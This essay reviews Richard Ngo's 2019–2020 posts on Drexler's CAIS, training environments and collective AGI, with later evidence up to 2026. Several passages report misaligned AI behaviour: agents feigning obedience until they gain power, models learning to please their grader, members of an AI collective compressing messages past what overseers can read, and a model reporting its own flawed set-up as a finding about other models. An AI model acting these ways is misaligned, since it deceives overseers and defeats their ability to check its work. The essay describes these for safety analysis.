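# Richard Ngo's 2019–2020 posts on how AGI might be built and copied, and his dispute with Wei Dai over economies of scale

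## The posts, their authors and the 2019 debate about AI services

In 2019 and 2020, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published several posts on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come about and what would happen once people could copy it. AGI means an AI that performs at human level across a wide range of tasks, including ones for which it had little specific training. Nobody had built one when Ngo wrote. The posts appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk, and other writers disputed them in the comments.

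Ngo was then a research engineer on the AGI safety team at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. He worked there from October 2018 to September 2020, according to The Org's *Richard Ngo*. He then spent a year on a doctorate at Cambridge about the analogy between the development of AI and the evolution of human intelligence, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him in 2022. He dropped the doctorate in 2021 to join OpenAI, and resigned in November 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported his message to colleagues, in which he wrote that the past year's events had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He now works independently on how small agents combine into larger ones, according to MATS's *Richard Ngo*.

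Ngo wrote four of the five main pieces, and Wei Dai, another regular writer on the same forums, wrote the other:

- 12 January 2019: Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which LessWrong carries as *Comments on CAIS*, answered a report by the engineer Eric Drexler.
- 7 June 2019: Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that a company staffed by copies of one AGI would escape most of the internal friction that now limits the size of companies.
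- 22 May 2020: Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considered groups of individually general AIs that work together somewhat as people do.
- 17 July 2020: Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, took up the possibility that most kinds of training produce only narrow skill.
- 28 September 2020: Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave a chapter to how AGI might grow into superintelligence.

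Ngo set out his objections to Dai's post in the comments on *AGIs as collectives*, where Dai had pointed him to it in May 2020.

### How a model learns

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set the parameters by giving the network a task, measuring how badly it does with a single number called the loss, and reducing the loss by gradient descent. This procedure works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is the list of its slopes (one for each parameter) and η is a small number that sets the length of the step.

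Researchers often picture the loss as height on a map, called the loss landscape, where every point is one possible setting of the parameters. Training moves downhill using only the local slope, so it can end in a hollow well above the lowest valley. If a network that could reason about almost anything lies in the valley, and one that has merely memorised some tricks lies in the hollow, training may well produce the network that memorised tricks.

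The training environment largely shapes the landscape. It consists of the tasks, data or simulated world on which a model trains, and it determines what the model is rewarded for. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, for instance by making a move in a game, and receives a reward when things go well. The algorithm then makes the actions that led to reward more likely, without the environment providing example answers. DeepMind had committed heavily to this approach. Ngo recalled on the podcast Manifold that the laboratory did little work on language in his time there, because its leaders believed that intelligence required "grounded, embodied data", such as the data agents gather by moving around a simulated world.

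GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, came from nearly the opposite approach. It was a language model that learned by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, mostly from the internet, rather than by controlling a body or playing games. It could write poetry and produce sensible plans. Ngo told 80,000 Hours that, given a couple of examples, it could also often perform a task the user had just made up. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he explained why that ability matters. A system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but it needs to "get more out of less" when it faces a wide range of tasks, a long time horizon or a shortage of data. GPT-3 fell well short of AGI, and people disagreed about whether it could reason at all, but it was far more general than anything Ngo and Drexler could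 point to in January 2019, when Ngo's examples of current AI were image classifiers and Google Translate.

### Drexler's model

Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In it, he objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which many specialised AI systems together do what people had expected a single AGI to do. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler gives the example of a system that could translate better than any human, using a huge store of knowledge about the world, while its task was still only to translate the text it was given.

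The services are "comprehensive" because they include the development of new AI services. If no existing service meets a need, a development service can build one or assemble it from parts, so the collection as a whole can take on any task even though no single member can. Drexler thought AI would speed up its own improvement in the same dispersed way, with AI tools helping to make better AI tools across many systems and under human direction, without any agent having to rewrite itself. Ngo noticed a parallel with Drexler's earlier career, in which Drexler had argued for factories that build with atomic precision and against self-replicating nanomachines.

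Ngo's summary, which he revised after Drexler commented on drafts, gives three reasons to think that nothing in such a world would pursue a goal without limit. First, each service is myopic, built to do well on its present task without regard to the distant future. Second, customers would have little reason to want a single autonomous AI if services could do the same work as well or better. Third, a well-known theorem shows that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as though it were maximising some quantity, its utility, but this applies to a single agent, and a group whose members compete with and criticise one another need not maximise anything.

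Drexler still saw risks in a world of AI services. His report has a chapter on them, including that services could empower malicious people or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent.

### Ngo's reply

Ngo began with a large concession, saying he was "broadly sympathetic" to the claim that AI services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. By this he meant one system able to do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. He thought deep learning might keep succeeding wherever data was plentiful without ever producing general reasoning. A system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as they do. If that happened across the professions, society would change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way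 safety researchers feared.

He doubted that services could stay both safe and competitive as they improved. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Suppose a company wants to run a drug-discovery programme on services. If it keeps them small, with one to read papers and another to predict toxicity, somebody has to divide the programme into small tasks and combine the results. A rival with one agent that works on the whole problem may do better. The company can respond by enlarging the tasks until a single service plans all the research. That service would need foresight, broad knowledge and months of freedom to act, and showing that it is safe would be about as hard as showing that an AGI is.

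Ngo's case that small services would lose rests mainly on tasks that cannot be split into separate parts. His example was writing the post itself, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, that kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote essays. He accepted that an AGI might contain many modules, but he objected to requiring people to specify or even understand them when networks that learned their own internal divisions were already beating human designs. And if "service" covers any useful computation, then each lobe of the brain is a service, and the term is no longer useful for reasoning about safety.

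Even where tasks can be separated, people use much the same faculties for most of them. If hundreds of services each need to understand language, people and cause and effect, Ngo expected developers to find it cheaper to merge them. They would save more if the merged system could learn new tasks quickly, as people do, because they would not have to retrain it. By then they would have an AGI. This seems to be ordinary commercial reasoning, and it is the strongest part of the reply. Dai later gave another reason to merge services, the cost of getting them to cooperate when their aims differ.

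Ngo also argued that we should expect AGI to resemble the only general intelligence we know of, which is a species of individuals with open-ended goals. This argument is weaker because it relies on one example, and Drexler's main complaint was that biological examples mislead. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, treats his rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking. Ngo thought the comparison held best if progress in AI came, like evolution's, from semi-random search with a great deal of computing power, and less well if it came from principled design.

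In his remaining objections, Ngo grants that AI would arrive as services, as Drexler expected, but argues that efficiency would then push people out of the loop. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI recommends or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep them. The narrow systems would then consolidate into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an instruction as open-ended as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and by Ngo's account considered it more relevant than other threats. But he thought it avoidable, arguing in his report that competition gives little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that people can guide and monitor fast AI research from outside its central loop. The two men therefore disagreed about whether keeping human judgement at the top would eventually do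 a company more harm than good.

Combining the services for an unfamiliar task takes a broad understanding of the world, and Ngo thought that an overseer trained to do this could itself be dangerous. It would have superhuman planning ability and would have to follow projects for as long as they lasted, and if it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to reach them. He guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too. They would then still disagree about how well the split version would compete, an empirical question that neither could settle in 2019.

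Ngo was less sure of his advice to researchers, which was to keep studying unbounded agents even if services came first. He thought someone would eventually build such agents and that it would be unwise to count on global coordination to prevent it. He also thought they were much more likely than services to cause a catastrophe, so a smaller proportional cut in that risk could achieve more. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes four and a half. The conclusion depends on how hard each cut is to make, and Ngo allowed for an exception if the risks from services proved much easier to reduce. He valued CAIS more as a research agenda than as a forecast.

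### The products of 2025 and 2026

Ngo did better on the question of merger. People now use one general model to draft contracts, translate letters and write software, and the legal model trained only on court documents never became the standard product. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, faulted it for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Its author had understood the report to describe developers training a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. The rise of general models also undercuts the mechanism behind Ngo's concession, since he had imagined services spreading because deep learning failed to become general.

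Drexler's picture is a much better fit for how people use these models. Coding agents split a job among sub-agents, each with a narrow assignment that ends when it reports back, and a person sets the goal and reviews the result. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler wrote that systems with many components had become dominant and that so-called agentic workflows organise "task-focused behavior rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". He was judging his own forecast, but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, also credited him with having seen, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent.

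Some cases fit both Ngo's account and Drexler's. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes how its writer used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build personal productivity tools that connect to Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and Google Drive, among others. A single general system built them all, as Ngo would have expected, but it produced limited tools made to order for one person, which is close to what Drexler meant by a service that develops new services.

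However, today's services are limited in a different way from those the two men discussed. In 2019 a translation system was narrow because it had learned only to translate. A sub-agent in a current product is often a copy of the same general model that assigned its task, and it is narrow because of its instructions, permissions and budget, all of which an operator can quickly loosen. Such sub-agents are closer to the collective AGI of Ngo's 2020 post than to the specialised systems of CAIS.

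Drexler now has a fuller answer to the worry about an overseer. He recommends an arrangement in which competing models propose plans and other models criticise them. People choose among the plans, specialised systems carry out parts of the chosen plan within fixed budgets, and monitors watch for trouble, so no single system directs the whole. This would meet Ngo's objection as long as people actually choose the plans. They still do in most current products, but the human chief executive in Ngo's example also had the final say until keeping one no longer improved the company's decisions.

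## Whether the training environment limits progress towards AGI

In his 2019 reply to Drexler, Ngo allowed that deep learning might keep producing narrow systems and never produce general reasoning. In July 2020 he looked at why that might happen. People who forecast AGI mostly track computing power and algorithms, and Ngo thought they were paying too little attention to the training environment. A network might be large enough for general intelligence and train indefinitely, yet learn only narrow skills because nothing in its training pushed it to develop more general ones.

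### Easy and hard paths

Ngo asked how far an AGI would outperform a narrow model in a given environment, and whether training could reach the AGI. In terms of the loss landscape, these questions are how much lower the loss is at the AGI than elsewhere, and whether following the gradient leads there or gets stuck in a local minimum on the way.

An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose that in one environment the best specialist has a loss of 0.12, a generalist has a loss of 0.10, and the loss rises to at least 0.30 on every route between them. Gradient descent will settle on the specialist, because the loss would have to rise by at least 0.18 before it could end up 0.02 lower. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a random sample of the data at each step. The noise in these estimates can carry a network over a low ridge, but usually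 not over a high one.

In another environment, the specialist has a loss of 0.60 and the generalist 0.10, and the loss falls all the way along the path from one to the other. Memorised tricks get the network to 0.60, and after that it can improve only by understanding more. Training then takes it to 0.10, although nobody planned this.

The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments are like the second. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among those that combine many separate tasks, so designers would have to find the features that keep a model from getting stuck in local optima. Ngo suggested that these might include realistic simulations and certain kinds of human feedback. He treated the two hypotheses as ends of a spectrum. Rohin Shah, summarising the post for his Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if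 an AGI would do best in most environments, since the steepest slopes may lead training away from it.

### The case for hard paths

The argument depends on Ngo's assumption that future network designs would have only weak inductive biases, meaning that they would leave most of what a model learns to its training. A network whose design strongly inclined it to reason might become general in almost any environment. Ngo based this assumption on the "bitter lesson" of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who argued that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Ngo also assumed that developers would keep using something like stochastic gradient descent, since a perfect optimiser would go straight to the lowest point regardless of any hills in the way.

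Ngo's first evidence came from the history of AI, in which researchers had repeatedly picked a task that seemed to demand general intelligence, solved it, and found that it didn't. The systems built to play chess, Go and the video game StarCraft were superb at their game and useless outside it. Neural networks learn what their feedback rewards, and large ones can memorise random answers. Ngo thought that anyone who now claims to know which tasks would force a model to become general should ask how their position differs from that of the researchers who once said the same of chess.

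There is also a difficulty in the mathematics of training. A developer with N training tasks minimises the average loss

(1/N) × [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)],

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on task i of a network with parameters θ. An AGI must also do well on tasks outside that sum, and nothing in the formula rewards it for doing so. Ordinary machine learning faces a mild version of this problem whenever a model meets new data, but there the new data usually resemble the old. Developers can add tasks, though never all the tasks they would want an AGI to handle. They can also use regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Ngo expected regularisation to help, but he saw no good account of how it would produce the sort of leap that lets people do mathematics, for which they never evolved.

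Humans became generally intelligent without anybody designing their environment, but Ngo argued that this doesn't show that suitable environments are common. Only successful environments contain anyone to ask the question. Suppose general intelligence evolves on one inhabited planet in ten, or on one in ten million. If the universe has enough planets, then under either hypothesis everyone who asks will have come from an environment that worked. The observation has a probability of 1 either way, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged. Some philosophers would disagree, because they hold that we should favour hypotheses under which more observers exist. By that rule, our existence is evidence that general intelligence evolves easily.

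Ngo conceded that humans might still be good evidence if our history contained no special conditions, but he thought it contained many, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and the ability to speak. The list alone proves little, because one could write a similar list for any trait of any species, but it shows how much a designer might have to get right.

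He then proposed a thought experiment in which another species is given as many neurons as a human has, without adding weight or using more energy. Its body stays fixed while its brain evolves for a hundred million years or so, away from humans. Ngo expected almost any species to gain some narrow abilities that suited its way of life, but he doubted that most would ever do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Some animals are too solitary to gain much from communication. Others can't handle complex tools, or would soon exploit their neighbours so easily that more intelligence wouldn't help them. One commenter summarised the argument using the example of elephants, which are social and long-lived but didn't evolve intelligence like ours.

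This is an intuition about an experiment nobody can run, and Ngo noted that selection effects also apply to it. Even if many animals would succeed, that might be because they share something with us that AI training lacks, such as sexual selection or the small storage capacity of DNA, which might act as a regulariser. He later claimed in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that chimpanzees do have general intelligence and fall so far short of us mainly because evolution never selected for using it to learn economically valuable skills, which makes the step from apes to humans look smaller.

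AI researchers, unlike evolution, can design a training environment for a purpose. For example, a model that trains on gigabytes of text doesn't have to invent language. Ngo accepted this but expected other features to be harder to supply. Even the best video games fell far short of letting a player handle objects as freely as a hand does. A model might also need thousands or millions of example theories before it learned to reason scientifically instead of repeating known science. Collecting them, if that was even possible, would slow development significantly.

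Ngo remained very uncertain how common easy paths were, but he found the hard paths hypothesis plausible and thought it should lead people to expect AGI somewhat later than they otherwise would.

### Replies in the comments

One commenter objected that environments were clearly not what was holding researchers back. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a program that implemented its rules. A single agent still couldn't master the standard suite of 57 Atari games, and training it on several hundred more would not have helped. GPT-3's developers had so much text that the model didn't get through all of it even once. In reinforcement learning, more computing power also produces more data, because an agent that runs for longer in a simulator gathers more experience.

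Ngo replied that these examples concern progress on existing environments, whereas he was asking whether better ones would bring AGI closer. One improvement might be to mark which passages in GPT-3's text contained good reasoning. He suggested imagining that the field had 10,000 times its current computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future, and asking whether people would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI. If they wouldn't, environments will become the limit unless someone works on them in the meantime. But he granted that the claim was "much weaker" for 2020 than for the coming decades, which concedes most of the commenter's point.

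Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like algorithms, disputed the assumption about inductive bias. He suspected that human intelligence took so long to evolve because of chicken-and-egg problems: speech is useless without listeners who can interpret it, and an animal has no use for the skills of a technological society until it lives in one. An AI that learns from human language avoids these problems. Byrnes thought GPT-3 had already picked up many human concepts but was held back by its architecture, the transformer. A different architecture, trained on the same text, might become an AGI.

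Ngo thought a better architecture would help by being more powerful in general, and he doubted that anyone would build one specifically suited to reasoning. To him, GPT-3's success at language, arguably without being able to reason, suggested that predicting text might not require reasoning. He considered this the same kind of evidence as Deep Blue's success at chess, though significantly weaker. Byrnes held that reasoning needs a kind of computation that transformers don't perform at any size. Open models that reason at length, such as Olmo 3, are still transformers, which supports Ngo on this point.

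Shah shared Ngo's doubts about text prediction but drew a different lesson from GPT-3, which showed enough generality that he began to think designing the environment might not be so difficult. He shortened his forecast, because the plausibility of hard paths had been one of his main reasons for expecting AGI later than many colleagues did. Ngo agreed, in the comments on his post that same month, that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. Readers who know only the post will think he was more committed to hard paths than he was.

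Another commenter found the argument good enough to be worrying, and urged anyone with an insight into which features produce general intelligence to keep it private, arguing that it would speed up AI more than it would help make AI safe. Ngo would have withheld a specific trick for generating environments, but he wanted the broad possibilities discussed openly. He argued that safety research depends more on good ideas than capabilities research does, and that most of the forum's readers worked on safety.

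By September 2020 Ngo sounded more optimistic. In the superintelligence chapter of *AGI safety from first principles*, he considered how developers might train an AI chief executive. The job includes setting strategy, hiring people and giving speeches, and doing any of these well depends on the company's industry, culture and rivals. Developers could hardly simulate all of that, and there have been far too few chief executives to supply the data that reinforcement learning needs. Ngo expected developers to train the AI on other tasks where data was plentiful and rely on its skills carrying over, much as people run companies with brains that evolved for something else.

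This would fail if general intelligence depended on something peculiar to our ancestors' lives or the human brain. But Ngo now argued that developers could artificially recreate most of the plausible candidates, including a social arms race among agents. The two pieces are compatible, because something can be possible and still take decades, though Ngo's emphasis changed considerably in the ten weeks between them.

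### Environments in 2025 and 2026

Developers did find uses for more computing power. The general models that now draft contracts and write software were first trained on broad collections of text, which nobody had written to teach a machine to reason. This path was easier than Ngo had expected, and it owed little to the kind of environment he had in mind. DeepMind tried that kind of environment in *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, which the Alignment Newsletter described as training agents in rich simulated worlds so that they could play games they had never seen. The agents made progress on unfamiliar games.

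Ngo had also guessed that training on text alone would level off before it produced a model that could reason. Developers never tested that guess cleanly, because they added reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. This training required environments. An environment for a coding agent might contain software with a bug and a hidden test that checks whether the agent has fixed it. *'RL scaling' directory*, a reading list on gwern.net, includes a news report on start-ups that build replicas of Amazon and Gmail where agents can practise using the web. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *OpenAI's answer to Gemini 3* called the work laborious and noted that people generalise much more widely after far less practice. If models generalised as people do, developers would need fewer of these replicas.

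In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated how much developers could justify spending on training environments. He put OpenAI's total spending in 2025 at perhaps $30 billion and Anthropic's at about $6 billion. A twentieth of a budget on that scale could easily reach $1 billion, enough for ten million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He also considered the cost of computing. An attempt at a hard software task might cost between $0.10 and $1, and training might use between 100 and 1,000 attempts, so the computing for each environment would cost between $10 and $1,000. Greenblatt thought it could be reasonable to spend a similar order of magnitude on building the environment.

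A reader of his post expected the real figure to be nearer a tenth of the spending on computing. The reader argued that developers have an established way to buy more chips but can't quickly buy ten times as many good environments. Low spending on environments could therefore mean that they are hard to obtain, not that they are unimportant, so the amount spent can't settle the argument between Ngo and his first commenter.

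Greenblatt expected better reinforcement learning environments to drive a substantial part of AI progress over the next year or two, but not to make it jump above its trend. Some people predicted such a jump because they thought the environments used so far had been poor. Greenblatt believed that improvements in environments had already driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the trend included them. Long trends in AI are made up of many advances that look enormous to the people working on them, and without a steady supply of these, progress would fall below the trend. He also expected any effect from AIs building their own environments to arrive gradually, because they would first help people build mediocre ones.

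On this account, environments are a scarce input that developers must keep improving, though Greenblatt guessed that they probably wouldn't be the most important one. The evidence on his forecast is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend on its capabilities index. But Greenblatt was writing mainly about software engineering, and it isn't clear from Anthropic's result how much of the jump came from environments.

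Varied training may favour general strategies even though, as Ngo points out, training can't directly reward success on unseen tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the amount of computing held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. If there are a thousand environments, a trick that works in only one earns reward in a thousandth of the training, while a habit that helps in all of them earns reward throughout.

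Such a strategy may not be the one developers want. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of seeking reward, where a model works out what its grader will approve of and supplies that. *Physics of RL* reached a similar result with a toy model. The less inclined a model is to think about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be before such thinking takes over, following roughly a power law. The evidence from real models is more limited. Apollo Research and OpenAI had found a shift towards pleasing the grader in another model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same shift in Olmo 3 and did not find it.

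### Mathematics as a test of generality

Ngo used mathematics to illustrate human generality because evolution never selected for it, and he doubted that most animals would reach it even with as many neurons as we have. AI has since advanced very far in mathematics. Redwood Research noted that by September 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils that requires full proofs. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later set a record of 170 on Epoch's scale for mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

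Someone who believes in hard paths can reply that mathematics, like chess, is turning out to need less general intelligence than people thought. Mathematics is a favourable place to train because problems are plentiful and a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof, can grade any number of attempts. People do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes. But the comparison with chess fails in an important respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that lead in mathematics also write software and answer questions about law. Their scores in different fields are also fairly close. On the matching scale for software, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 164, against 167 for the leader.

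The unevenness also appears in work that is hard to grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models, whereas a competent researcher would probably have checked the set-up first.

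Newer models had not closed the gap a month later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important results. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on this work, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz cites, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

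That pattern roughly matches what Ngo's argument would predict, which is that ability is greatest where developers can build an environment that grades itself. Performance on messier work is also rising quickly, though. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% by the time Fable 5 was tested. Skills may be carrying over from other training, as Ngo hoped they would for his AI chief executive, or developers may have built environments that resemble freelance work. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the models were trained on. Having an AI run a large company for several years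 would be a better test of the two explanations, because the feedback is too slow and rare for anyone to train on directly.

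## Copying an AGI and the idea of a collective AGI

Whichever environment produces the first AGI, its developers will be able to copy it. A trained network is a file of parameters, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies at once. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo argued that people should consider what a large group of AGIs could do together as well as how intelligent each one is. If the members cooperate, the group will be more capable than any single member, and it might be useful to treat the group as one AGI. He first called such a group a "population AGI" and later adopted "collective AGI" to match the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage in *Superintelligence*.

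Ngo modeled the collective AGI on the human species. Millions of humans together took over the world from the chimpanzees, which no single human was intelligent enough to do, because they could pass on what they learned and build on it.

Ngo distinguished a collective AGI in four ways from a single AGI made of modules and from Drexler's CAIS, which also consist of parts that work together. First, the members of a collective learn individually and cooperate because it suits their own incentives, whereas developers train the modules of a single AGI together on one objective. Second, the members are much alike, and may start out as exact copies, while modules and services specialise in different tasks. Third, each member is generally intelligent, so a copy that has been writing software can switch to planning the next project, which a translation service couldn't do. Fourth, each member might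 have its own goals, on any scale.

### Two routes to a collective

Developers could produce a collective by training many agents together, or by training one AGI and copying it. Ngo discussed joint training in an earlier post, *Multi-agent safety*. Developers might, for example, reward agents in a simulated world for gathering food. To beat their rivals, the agents might work out the world's physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The developers want those skills and don't care about the food, so the reward gives them little control over the goals the agents pick up. An agent that had learned to hoard resources might keep that goal when its developers retrained it as a chief executive, and feign obedience until it had more power.

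An AGI can be copied however it was first developed. Its owners will want copies so they can get more useful work done, and if that work produces new knowledge, they will gain by letting the copies share it. Ngo became more committed to this prediction than to joint training. He included both in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* in January 2021, but warned that he didn't believe every claim as stated. In the comments he called himself a proponent of the claim that developers would deploy AGIs as collectives. He thought earlier training in teamwork would help the copies work together, but expected their general intelligence to let them learn this without it.

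By then Ngo's default picture of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, was a collective of copies. In the superintelligence chapter of *AGI safety from first principles*, he discussed replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement as three ways for AGI to reach that level. He said in the comments that, if he had to choose, he would expect AIs to gain more from their advantages in data, computing power and algorithms. He concentrated on the three in the chapter because people had discussed them less.

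### How many copies a training run would pay for

Copies are cheap because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Take a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token (a short piece of text). For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for N parameters. Training also has to work out the slopes for gradient descent, which takes about another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the same amount of computing would let the finished model process

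6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

The size of the network cancels out. If D is 15 trillion, the computation used for training is enough to generate 45 trillion tokens. A copy running continuously at 100 tokens a second, about thirty times as fast as a person talks, produces roughly 3.15 billion tokens in a year. The developers could therefore run about 14,000 copies for a year with the computation they used to train the first.

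This estimate leaves out several factors. Agents read as well as write, and an agent that reads ten tokens for each one it writes would cut the number to about 1,300, although systems can store and reuse some of the computation for text they have already read. Reinforcement learning would raise the number, because it adds to the training computation without adding to D. If it doubled that computation, the number would rise to about 28,000. The estimate also assumes that chips generate text as efficiently as they train, which they usually don't. Even with these corrections, anyone with enough computing power to train an AGI could run a great many copies of it.

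Another check is the price of output tokens, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists as $40 per million. At that price, a copy writing 100 tokens a second would cost $14.40 an hour, plus the charge for the tokens it read.

Copies can divide a large job among themselves, so replication adds speed even if no copy is more intelligent than the original. This is in some tension with Ngo's 2019 argument against CAIS, which relied on tasks that can't be split. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, describes how such tasks limit the speedup. If one agent must do a tenth of a job alone and a thousand copies share the rest perfectly, the job takes 0.1 + 0.9/1000 of the original time, which is only about 9.9 times as fast.

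Ngo saw part of this problem. He wrote that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating, because evolution would have shaped the parts of the larger brain to work together. Generality also helps a collective, since each member, unlike a narrow service, can understand the whole problem. But Ngo's example in 2019 was his own essay on Drexler, and a thousand copies of Ngo would probably not have written it much faster than he did.

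### Learning from one another and training successors

Ngo credited cultural learning with lifting humans above chimpanzees. One member of a collective makes a discovery, the others learn it, and they can all build on it. AIs may be better at this than people, because they can exchange information faster and because developers can copy a member after it has learned something.

Recursive improvement traditionally meant an AI rewriting its own code to become more intelligent, then using that intelligence to rewrite itself again. Ngo adapted the idea to neural networks. Because an AGI editing its own parameters directly would be something like a person performing surgery on their own brain, he expected AGIs to improve the architecture, data and training of the next model instead, as machine learning researchers do. Many copies in a collective could do this work at once.

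Computing power might limit how fast the copied researchers could make progress. They have to test ideas by training models, and adding a thousand researchers doesn't add any chips. The copies may even compete with the experiments for the existing chips. Copying the researchers will speed up progress a great deal if ideas are scarce, but much less if experiments are.

### Comparison with a single AGI

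Ngo then asked which would be more dangerous, a collective or a single AGI that could do as much high-level work, such as scientific research, as all the collective's members combined.

Ngo hoped that a collective might be easier for people to understand. Its members need a common language, whereas the modules inside one network may develop private ways of communicating. Developers could also limit how much data the members exchange, which might make the messages easier to follow. Donald Hobson, a commenter, agreed that a narrow channel would force the members to send only what mattered most. But he pointed out that they would also compress their messages, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who can't decompress it. Limiting bandwidth might therefore make the messages unreadable to people.

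Ngo also thought a collective would be more flexible, because its members could change their rules for debating or sharing work, whereas training fixes how the modules of a single AGI fit together. Hobson saw no evidence that an AGI's internal structure had to be hard to modify, since many of the reasons human brains are hard to modify don't apply to software.

A collective AGI might be harder to retrain than a single one. Developers can train a single AGI on a new objective as before, but when a group works on one task, they have to work out which members deserve the credit. Suppose a team earns a reward of 10, and one member tries a new skill that would eventually raise it to 15. The others aren't used to the change, so the reward first drops to 7, and the member is trained to stop using the skill. Ngo thought this would be hardest if developers had trained one AGI alone and then copied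 it, because their methods for training groups might be less advanced. But they could also retrain the original and replace every copy with the new version. That would change how each member behaves alone, though developers would still have to check how the new copies behaved together.

Ngo was least sure about agency, the degree to which a system pursues goals of its own. He thought a collective would probably be less agentic than a single AGI because its members might want different things. But competition could push the group towards dangerous behaviour that no member intended, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. He concluded that how the individual members were trained would matter most, and that if the training was the same, it was unclear which design people should prefer.

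Hobson doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between one AI and many. Two agents might be identical, share a network but have different memories, or have only their architecture in common. He suggested that we could count agents as separate if they have different ultimate goals, or if each would keep pursuing goals after being disconnected from the others. These tests give different answers for a team of copies that all work for one user. The copies are one agent by the first test because they have the same goal, but many by the second because each could carry on alone.

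### The dispute over "safer"

In the comments on *AGIs as collectives*, Dai objected to the comparison itself and asked what Ngo meant by "safer". Ngo answered that the main arguments for expecting AGI to be dangerous depend on it having properties such as agency, unbounded goals and the ability to improve itself. He considered an AGI with less of these properties safer because the arguments apply to it less.

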